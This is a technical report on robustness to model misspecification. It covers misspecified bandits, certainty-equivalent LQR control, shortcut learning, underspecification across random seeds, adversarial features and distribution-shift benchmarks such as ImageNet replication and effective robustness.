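Most real problems have too many states and actions to estimate each one separately. Developers therefore describe every action by d numbers (features) and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. Suppose no choice of weights fits exactly, but some choice predicts the reward of every action to within ε. Someone who knew these weights would lose at most 2ε by picking the action with the highest prediction, but a learner who has to find them can lose far more.

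In a one-step task, a learner tries actions and observes their rewards. There are a million actions, each described by a vector of 10,000 features with length 1. In so many dimensions, the million vectors can be chosen to be nearly at right angles, with no two having an inner product (the sum of the products of their corresponding features) larger than 0.075 in absolute value. One secret action has a reward of 0.135, and all the others have a reward of exactly zero. A linear model whose weights are 0.135 times the secret action's features predicts that action's reward correctly and is off by at most 0.135 × 0.075, or about 0.01, for any other action.

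The features are therefore accurate to within 0.01, but they do not help the learner find the secret action. Every other action returns zero, so a failed try only rules out that one action. After a thousand tries, the learner has a one in a thousand chance of having found the secret action. If it stops there, it almost certainly loses 0.135, more than 13 times the model's error. With k actions and d features, the ratio of loss to model error in this construction is about √(d/(4 ln k)), so multiplying the number of features by a hundred makes the loss ten times as large for the same k and ε.

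Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, showed that a learner can always find an action whose reward is within a constant times ε√d of the best by testing a well-chosen set of actions whose size is roughly proportional to d. In reinforcement learning, their corresponding bound is of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², provided that the features approximate the value of every policy and the learner can query a simulator from any state.

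A loss this large requires three conditions. There must be far more actions than the learner can try, since with only a thousand it could test them all. The errors must hide the best action, which is a worst case that random errors would not produce. And the learner must know nothing about the errors beyond their limit ε, because knowing more about where the features fail could narrow the search.

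More recent work extends such results to methods that resemble current practice. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies learners that are penalised, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for departing from a reference policy. Earlier guarantees for these learners assumed realisability. The new bound on *regret*, the total shortfall compared with the best policy, includes a term for misspecification and reduces to the standard result when the model is correct. The paper also notes that what a learner can achieve depends critically on how misspecification is defined. One definition limits the error of every single action, as in the example above, and another limits the average error over the actions a policy takes.

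### Treating an estimated plant as the true one

The linear-quadratic regulator shows more precisely when a designer should plan for model error and when it is better to ignore it. In discrete time, the state x of the plant follows

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where u is the command and w is random noise. The designer wants the lowest average of a quadratic cost but has only estimates of the matrices A and B. *Certainty equivalence* means designing the best controller for the estimates as if they were true.

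Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, propose a robust alternative. They estimate A and B from experiments, bound the error of each estimate, and search for a controller that stabilises every plant within these bounds and has a low guaranteed cost. If the errors are at most ε and small enough, the cost exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times ε. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the certainty-equivalent controller does better when ε is very small, because its extra cost is at most a constant times ε². Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√N, where N is the number of experiments, so quadrupling N halves the first bound on extra cost and divides the second by four.

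The square appears because a controller's cost, as a function of its settings, is flat at the minimum. A small error in the model shifts the settings by a proportional amount, and a small shift away from the minimum raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the shift.

A one-variable version of the system that Dean and colleagues tested shows both the flat minimum and its limits. The true plant is xₜ₊₁ = 1.01xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, so x grows by 1 percent per step without control. The cost is the average of 0.001x² + u². The controller applies u = −kx, and the loop is stable if 1.01 − k lies between −1 and 1, so k must be above 0.01. The designer knows everything except the coefficient 1.01 and chooses the k that would be best if an estimate of that coefficient were correct.

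| Estimated coefficient | Chosen k | Cost above the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (correct) | 0.042 | 0 |
| 1.005 | 0.036 | 1.7% |
| 1.00 | 0.031 | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.023 | 36% |
| 0.97 | 0.013 | 308% |
| 0.95 | 0.009 | unlimited |

Halving the error from 0.01 to 0.005 divides the extra cost by a little more than four, consistent with the theorem. But when the estimate is more than about 0.053 too low, the controller is too weak to stop x from growing, and the cost has no limit. The slope at the assumed model is zero, as it was for the fixed-force car, but the margin is only about 5 percent.

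Given an estimate of 0.95 that may be wrong by 0.06, a robust designer would plan for the worst plant in the range, which has the coefficient 1.01, and choose k = 0.042. This controller works for every plant in the range, but if the estimate is exactly right, its cost is 68 percent higher than necessary. With an estimate of 1.01 and a possible error of only 0.01, the excess from planning for the worst plant is about 5 percent.

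The guarantees differ greatly in the errors they allow. For this plant, Dean and colleagues' condition holds for errors in the coefficient up to about 0.0065. If the unspecified constant in Mania and colleagues' theorem is 1, the theorem applies only to errors below about one millionth. The certainty-equivalent controller works far beyond this range, so the theorem's condition is very conservative. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires a much smaller ε than the robust one, and conclude that robustness to model error matters when the uncertainty is moderate.

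The theorem of Mania and colleagues is consistent with Doyle's counterexample, in which an optimal controller failed because its actuator was 1 percent too strong. Both results cover controllers with a Kalman filter, but the theorem holds only for errors below a limit that depends on the plant, and no single limit works for all plants. Its constants grow when the optimal loop is close to instability or the costs are badly balanced. Doyle's example shows that the limit can be below 1 percent, and much lower with other weights.

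A designer cannot check the condition directly either, because the constants depend on the true plant. In Dean and colleagues' simulations, which had three variables instead of one, the certainty-equivalent controller often had a lower cost than the robust ones when it stabilised the plant, but after 60 experiments of six steps each, it did so in only about 80 of 100 trials. The designer needed a separate stability test to detect the failures. The robust procedure finds no solution when the uncertainty is too large, so the designer knows to collect more data.

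## The unstated assumptions of deep learning

The designer of a linear-quadratic regulator can list her assumptions about the plant, which are two matrices and a noise distribution, but the developer of a deep network usually has no such list. Developers train a network to recognize cats in photographs because nobody can write down equations for what a cat looks like. The network's success still depends on conditions that may fail, and a condition that its designers never wrote down is called an *implicit assumption*.

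If robustness means low sensitivity to wrong assumptions, researchers have to specify a network's assumed model. This could be the distribution of the training data, or the preferences that developers build into the architecture, the loss and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). There may also be no assumed model, in which case researchers have to define robustness by the network's behaviour alone.

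### The training distribution

Learning theory mostly takes the training distribution P as the assumed model, so the mismatch between model and reality is the distribution shift. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, the computer scientist Sara Beery said the standard setting assumes that the training and test distributions are equal, which is "never true in the real world". Even a dataset of billions of images goes out of date when snow falls, a camera maker changes its sensor, or something rare becomes common.

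The training distribution P does not determine what the network learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the locations. At least three rules fit the training data, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and more data from P would fit all three as well.

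Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like the one about location a *shortcut*. It works on test data drawn from P but fails on data that differ systematically. Their real examples include networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. Another is a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray, and so could use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

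Cows stand on grass in the training data, so a network that relies on grass to recognise them is not wrong about P. Another network trained on the same pictures might rely on the animal's shape. If the assumed model is P, both networks share it, but only the one that relies on grass fails on pictures of cows on a beach.

### Assumptions in the loss

Geirhos and colleagues argue that data cannot replace assumptions. They call all of a model's assumptions together its *inductive bias*. Developers can identify some of these assumptions by asking under what conditions each component of the training pipeline would be the right choice.

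For the squared error, the answer is exact. Suppose every label y equals f(x) plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation σ for every input x. The probability density of a label is then

(1/(σ√(2π))) × exp(−(y − f(x))²/(2σ²)).

For n independent examples these densities multiply, and the negative logarithm of the product is

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/(2σ²) + n log(σ√(2π)).

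The last term does not depend on f, so the function that makes the observed labels most probable is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

If errors are measured in standard deviations, the correct function has an average squared error of 1 and therefore an average loss of 0.5. A label wrong by ten standard deviations has a loss of 10²/2 = 50, as much as a hundred ordinary labels combined. Under the normal model such a label practically never occurs, so training will distort the function considerably to make the label more probable.

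*Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning* (Lederer, 2020) studies losses that grow more slowly than the squared error. The table compares three of them with the squared error. The last column gives the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly the wrong label pulls the prediction towards it in a training step.

| Loss for an error a | Average with clean normal noise | Loss at a = 10 | Pull at a = 10 |
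|---|---|---|---|
| Squared: a²/2 | 0.50 | 50 | 10 |
| Absolute: \|a\| | 0.80 | 10 | 1 |
| Huber, k = 1 | 0.42 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Cauchy: log(1 + a²) | 0.53 | 4.6 | 0.2 |

Each of these losses also corresponds to a noise distribution. The absolute error is the right loss for noise with exponential tails, and the Cauchy loss is right for noise from the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

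A developer can use the squared error without assuming that the noise is normal. With unlimited data, the function that minimises it gives the average label for each input, whatever the shape of the noise, provided the variance is finite. When data are limited, the shape of the noise affects the precision of the estimate. Most theory for deep networks assumes that the noise is bounded or has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For losses with a limited slope, Lederer proves a guarantee that needs only finite second moments, though it can worsen exponentially with the number of layers.

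The assumption of *constant* noise can fail too. Suppose half the labels come from an instrument with a standard deviation of 1 and half from one with a standard deviation of 3. The best estimate of an average gives each reading from the noisier instrument a ninth of the weight of a reading from the other. Minimising the squared error weights all readings equally, so it takes about 2.8 times as much data to reach the same precision.

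Classifiers are usually trained with *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the recorded label. The same argument justifies this loss if each label is drawn at random according to the probabilities the network should learn. For pictures of cats this is only an analogy, since a given photograph either shows a cat or doesn't. A probability of 95 percent describes disagreement among the people who labelled the photograph, or the network's uncertainty.

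The cross-entropy loss is 6.9 for a recorded label to which the network gives probability 0.001, about 135 times the loss for one to which it gives 0.95. The label's influence on training is much less extreme, because networks compute probabilities from raw scores and the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to any one score is never more than 1. A mislabelled picture therefore acts more like an outlier under Huber's loss than under the squared error.

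Language models are trained with cross-entropy to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Splitting a text this way involves no assumption, because the probability of any text is exactly the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Assumptions enter when the model writes, because the earlier tokens come from existing texts in training, but many of them come from the model itself in use. If each new token had a 0.1 percent chance of making the text unlike anything in the training data, and the model never recovered, this would happen in 63 percent of answers with 1,000 tokens.

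### Assumptions in the rest of the pipeline

A *convolution* slides one small set of weights over the whole image, so a pattern gives the same response wherever it appears. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a layer that connects every pixel to each of 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, while a convolution with a three-by-three filter has nine. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, though this holds only if the later layers also ignore location. The convolution restricts the functions that the network can compute, but it is not a probability model and does not follow from a noise distribution.

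*Data augmentation* adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirror images, and keeps their labels. This assumes that the alteration never changes the correct label. A mirrored cat is still a cat, but a mirrored b becomes a d. Augmentation also makes it less clear that P is the assumed model, because the network now trains partly on altered images.

*Weight decay* adds a penalty of c/2 times the sum of the squared weights. If the rest of the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the total is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Bayesian posterior whose prior treats the weights as independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1/c. This prior only loosely describes anyone's beliefs, since developers tune c by trial and error, as they do for any regularisation. It also applies to the weights rather than the network's behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies its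 input by two weights in turn computes the same function with weights 2 and 2 as with 4 and 1, but the sum of squares is 8 for the first pair and 17 for the second.

The optimiser also affects which solution a program learns when several fit the training data equally well. Suppose a program predicts the temperature as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two thermometers that always agreed in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so their difference stays the same. If they start at 0 and 0, they end at 0.5 and 0.5. If they start at 0.6 and −0.2, they end at 0.9 and 0.1.

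If the second thermometer breaks and reads 10 degrees too high, the program with equal weights is wrong by 5 degrees and the other by 1 degree. This difference in sensitivity came from the starting weights, because the training data, the loss and the type of model favoured neither program. In deep learning, developers draw the starting weights at random.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

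D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different networks that do about equally well on fresh data from P. D'Amour and Heller's later summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), describes it as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

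Underspecification, where the data fit several sets of parameter values equally well, can make predictions unreliable even when the assumed model is exactly right. D'Amour and colleagues use the standard equations for an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 2.5 grows by the same 0.1 per day as one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. But the equations predict that about 2 percent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 30 percent in the second. A fitting program returns one of these forecasts or something in between, depending on the parameter values it starts from.

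To look for the same problem in deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained each network repeatedly, changing little besides the *random seed*, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They checked that the copies did equally well on ordinary test data, then gave them *stress tests*, inputs designed to probe a particular kind of behaviour. If every copy fails the same way, the training data is the likely cause. For example, surgeons often mark suspicious moles with ink, so any accurate network trained on such photographs should learn to look for ink. If the copies fail differently, the training pipeline does not determine the behaviour being tested.

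One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Another used 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, which shared the same initial training on 300 million images and differed only in their later training on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across copies, both in percent.

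| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Strong change of contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Strong change of brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. Pixelation lowered accuracy by 56 points on average, far more than the copies differed from each other. Underspecification explains why one copy is a few points better than another, but not the large loss of accuracy they had in common.

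The language experiment used BERT, a model with 340 million parameters. D'Amour and colleagues trained it from scratch five times and then trained each version 20 times on each task. On the usual test of deciding whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 networks were right 96.0 to 96.5 percent of the time. The stress test used sentences that mention a profession and whose wording is enough to settle the answer without stereotypes. Across professions, the correlation between a network's gender preferences and the actual share of women ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 among the networks, and from 0.3 to 0.7 in a task about the similarity of sentences.

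The random seeds of both the original and the later training mattered, so a developer who builds on somebody else's model can inherit tendencies it acquired by chance. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the result of a stress test applies to the one trained network tested, not to its architecture or learning algorithm.

The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on ordinary test images, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). In an analysis they call exploratory, D'Amour and colleagues tested the variation in a network that classifies skin conditions separately for four skin types, and only one stood out (p = 0.03). Four independent tests would produce a result at least that extreme by chance about 11 percent of the time.

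These experiments count against treating the pipeline's inductive bias as the whole assumed model. The 50 ResNets had the same architecture, loss, optimiser and data, but differed in how much pixelation harmed their performance. Adding the seed to the list of assumptions would not solve this, because a developer's choice of seed doesn't express a belief about the world.

### Defining robustness by behaviour

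The remaining option is to do without an assumed model. Freiesleben and Grote observe that machine learning puts prediction before accurate representation, so capturing the structure of the world matters only if it improves a network's predictions. Their scheme of target and modifier needs no assumed model, because the modifier can be any change that someone might make. D'Amour and colleagues similarly start from a *contract*, an explicit statement of how the network should behave, and use stress tests that can show a violation.

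With this approach, a tester would find the problem with the thermometers at once by adding 10 degrees to one reading and watching the output. The tester would not need to know how the program arrived at its weights.

The disadvantage is that the tester has to think of each possible fault, such as a broken thermometer. Lehtomaki and colleagues could see from their plant's equations which gains and couplings might be wrong. A neural network has no comparable list of assumptions to check. Beery retells an exchange about robot vacuum cleaners that kept driving through dog mess. The makers reportedly collected a large and varied set of pictures of dog mess, and a customer replied that he wished they had done the same for rugs, because his machine mistook black stripes for cliffs.

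To apply this definition of robustness in practice, developers can use performance on the training distribution as the baseline and look to the components of the pipeline for what to vary. How much performance then changes depends on the particular finished network, so they can learn it only by testing that network.

### Features that people do not notice

Designers of stress tests tend to change things that people notice, such as the background or the lighting. This is sensible if networks use roughly the same features as people. *Adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny changes chosen to make a network err, gave researchers reason to doubt this assumption. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested it directly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

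They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Labels y are 1 or −1, and a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive after an adversary changes each input, within set limits, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*.

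Suppose that images of 10,000 pixels, like those in the adversarial training example, come in two classes, one 0.005 brighter than average and the other 0.005 darker. Each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. This noise hides the difference in any single pixel, but averaging over all pixels reduces its standard deviation to 0.001, so the average brightness separates the classes almost perfectly. An adversary who shifts every pixel by 0.01 towards the other class reverses the classification just as reliably. The average brightness is therefore a highly useful but non-robust feature, and a network that relies on it has learned P correctly.

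To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues changed each image in a training set very slightly until a normally trained network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They then trained new networks on only these relabelled images and tested them on normal images with correct labels.

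| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Slightly changed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Slightly changed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. The last row is more striking because every dog there might be relabelled "cat", so a network that learned what dogs look like and called them cats would get every normal dog wrong. The networks still reached 43.7 percent, so the tiny changes must have carried information about the new class that also holds for real photographs.

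Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced networks that did well on both normal and attacked images, so the brittleness does not come from the training method alone. They suggest viewing adversarial training as a prior that stops a network from relying on features people would not consider meaningful. In this report's terms, adversarial training adds an assumption that the data do not contain.

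Critics have mostly disputed how to interpret the accuracies. Ilyas and colleagues report two early objections. Gabriel Goh found that the small changes also add traces of robust features of the new class, which could account for a little of the accuracy when the new class is random. This cannot easily explain the accuracy in the last row, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so non-robust features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that use non-robust features.

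Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that non-robust features help networks that learn from labels but are of little use to networks that learn from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Li and colleagues therefore regard these features as shortcuts tied to a training method. This weakens the claim that the features are as real as ears and tails, but a classifier that learns from labels can still depend on them.

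*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical reply, asks whether such features belong to the objective world or are artifacts. It also cites an experiment in which people agreed with the machine's labels for certain adversarial images more often than chance would predict, so people may be able to perceive some of what the networks use.

A rival explanation of adversarial examples is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere. If three features share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, a full signal for one registers as −0.5 on each of the others. An attacker can combine many small disturbances of this kind. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, showed in toy models that changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and that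 adversarial training changes superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only the effect of adversarial training.

The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to store. On an artificial dataset whose non-robust features were known, the network dropped exactly those features.

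### Larger pretrained models

BERT and ResNet-50 are tiny by current standards, and their dependence on seeds and shortcuts may not hold for models trained on far more data. There is little evidence on seeds, because few people can afford to train a large model repeatedly. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare even for fine-tuning, the cheaper later stage of training.

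*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied the largest collection of repeated runs, 50 training runs of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Training mostly went the same way whatever the seed, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their random seed. Late in training, the predictions of larger models grew more alike again, while those of the smallest never did. Models agreed less reliably on rare tokens and on content words, such as nouns.

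*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results at 3 billion parameters for a standard model and one with an extra training stage on artificial data, with three random seeds each. Across seeds, the standard model's average score on a range of tasks varied by 0.5 points, while its grammar test score varied by 1.6. The effect of the extra stage on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher who used a single seed could have concluded either that it harms grammar or that it helps.

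This resembles a milder form of the pattern that D'Amour and colleagues found, in which averages are stable and specific abilities are less so. But three seeds give only a rough idea of the variation, and neither test was designed to expose shortcuts. If a company trains one of the largest models only once and millions of people use it, they all get the same accidental preferences, and there is no second training run to reveal them.

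Comparing several answers from one model is a poor way to find its unstated assumptions. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), which studies underspecified requests rather than underspecified training, tested coding models on short programming tasks whose descriptions left the intended behaviour open. All ten programs that a model wrote for a task behaved identically on 50 to 73 percent of such tasks, depending on the model and benchmark version. In those cases the model had settled on one reading, and its consistency gave the user no sign that there were others.

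The evidence from larger models is clearer on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 misleading patterns to test 15 large models that answer questions about images, and found that even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Extra training on artificial examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen, but lowered their overall performance. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models use a sentence's grammatical form as a clue to its subject area. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because nobody outside the companies could confirm what those models had trained on. It did not test models that reason step by step.

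Some of these shortcuts may be necessary for accuracy. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained language models on artificial biographies in which certain family names often went with certain attributes. The models then stated false attributes with high confidence, and methods for detecting invented facts failed to catch them. The paper also proves that a simplified type of learner must rely on such correlations to generalise well. Like the ink on the moles, these correlations improve accuracy on P, so a better search for the most accurate model would still find one that relies on them.

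But more varied data can remove some shortcuts. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on simple rules in which each token tended to play a fixed role, then reversed the roles in the test. When the roles were completely fixed in training, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens memorised the tokens' roles and failed the reversed test. Models with a larger vocabulary learned the rule and passed, although memorising roles would have worked on every training example. Geirhos and colleagues had warned that making a dataset larger does not remove its shortcuts. Both findings can hold if variety matters rather than size, since a million more photographs of cows on grass would not include any cows on a beach.

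## Measuring the sensitivity of trained networks

Developers measure the sensitivity of a trained network by running it on changed inputs. Most often, they compare its average accuracy on one changed dataset with its accuracy on ordinary test data. They estimate the worst case by searching a stated set of changes for the most harmful ones, and the margin by looking for the smallest change that makes the network err on a given input.

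The average drop resembles the slope because it measures the change in performance for one mismatch, but testers can rarely say how large that mismatch is.

### A second ImageNet test set

One of the mildest shifts is a new test set made in the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built one for ImageNet. They took candidate photographs from Flickr, as the original team had, choosing images uploaded in about the same period. Paid online workers saw grids of 48 images and marked those that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who marked it is its *selection frequency*.

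The grids also contained images from the original test set, so Recht and colleagues could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in each original class. They then chose ten new images per class to match that distribution. After removing wrong labels by hand, they had 10,000 images.

Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, an influential early deep network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop.

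Another suspect was overuse of the old test set. Researchers had tuned their models on it for years, which could have inflated the scores. In that case later models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and better models lost slightly less. The new accuracy was roughly

1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old images was worth 1.11 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might have inflated all scores by the same amount, which this comparison would not reveal. They think a difference between the two sets of images is the likelier cause, and they showed how little it takes by choosing images from the same candidates in three ways.

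| How the new images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with 0.7 or more | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, yet they disagree even on whether the models got worse.

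In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. They explain it with two piles of coins, one of fair coins and one of coins rigged to always land heads. Someone tosses every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. The records of these coins match those of the rigged coins, but about half of them will land tails on the next toss.

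Ten workers give a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency. Most Flickr candidates are worse than ImageNet's images, so a candidate's high score is more likely to be due to luck. When 40 new workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remain unexplained. The networks did lose accuracy on the new images, but those images were harder than intended.

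### Accuracy on the line

The regular relation between old and new accuracy turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models on several pairs of datasets. They plotted each accuracy a as Φ⁻¹(a), the point below which a standard normal value falls with probability a. This *probit scale* stretches the ranges near 0 and 100 percent, where accuracies would otherwise crowd together. The table shows how much of the variation in new accuracy a straight line explains.

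| Original data | Changed data | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new test set of the same kind | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | The test set of Recht and colleagues | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 99.0% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 98.4% |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | Cameras in other places | 88.1% (pretrained models) |

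On CIFAR-10, training models for longer, on more data or with other settings moved them along the line but not off it. Even older methods that don't use deep networks lay on the same line.

The bounds of Ben-David and colleagues give no reason to expect this linear pattern, since they allow any accuracies within their limits. Vepakomma notes in *Robustness in train and test time* that photographs of dogs in forests and on roads are very far apart by the usual distance measures, because so many unimportant pixels differ. The bound can then be nearly useless even though the actual accuracies follow a line.

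Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce one. Each image has a difficulty τ, which is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), which is the probability that τ plus standard normal noise is below s. That sum is normal with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so the classifier's accuracy over all images is

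Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

On the probit scale this is a linear function of s, so accuracies on two test sets are linear in each other. If σ is 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average, every classifier loses 0.35 on this scale. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy falls to 97.6 percent, one with 90 percent falls to 82.3, and one with 60 percent falls to 46.0. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

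The line does not appear for every shift. In one dataset, models must recognise tumours in images of breast tissue from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95 percent accuracy on the original hospitals' images scored from about 50 percent, the level of guessing, to 95 percent on the new hospital's images. Miller and colleagues also found that adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images breaks the pattern. On the animal photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from those trained from scratch.

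Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse after the shift, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found on real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Developers who choose among models by ordinary accuracy will then miss the ones that do best after the shift. According to Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, wrong labels in the training data can cause this inverse correlation if the inputs also contain features irrelevant to the task.

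### Raw drops and effective robustness

In the model of Recht and colleagues, the same increase in difficulty costs one classifier 1.4 points and another 14, only because their accuracy was different to begin with. Ranking networks by their raw drop therefore mostly ranks them by ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed to measure the distance from the line instead. They define the *effective robustness* of a network f as

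ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its accuracies before and after the shift. The function β gives the accuracy after the shift that the line predicts for a network with accuracy acc₁. To find β, they fit the line to networks trained without any special measures for robustness.

Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set, and their line for it predicts new accuracy as 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7. The last column below shows the distance from that line.

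| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with automatic augmentation | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | +1.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | +0.3 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | −0.1 |
| Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | +1.1 |

The Wide ResNet is twice as robust as the older method when measured by raw drop, but the older method is slightly ahead when measured by distance from the line. With only 2,000 new images, the difference in distance, 0.3 versus 1.1, is well within sampling error, so it would be safer to call the two equally robust by that measure.

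The raw drop is closer to the definition of robustness, which compares performance under P with performance under Q. Even a network exactly on the ImageNet line loses about 11 points. Effective robustness measures whether a training method improves performance under Q more than a general gain in accuracy would. Neither number is enough to decide which network a hospital should buy. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent and another whose accuracy falls from 90 to 76. The first is more robust by either measure, but the second makes slightly fewer mistakes on the changed data.

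A training method can also raise ρ by making a network worse, so Taori and colleagues add *relative robustness*, the change in acc₂ that the method causes. In one test they scored each network on the worst of about 20 neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to people. Adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line, but adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on those worst frames by 8.5 points.

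In tests of 204 ImageNet models, most methods meant to improve robustness had little or no effect on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but this helped by only a point or two, and not every time. One network trained on 300 million images scored 1.1 points above the accuracy expected from its performance on the original test set, while another trained on the same collection scored 0.2 points below.

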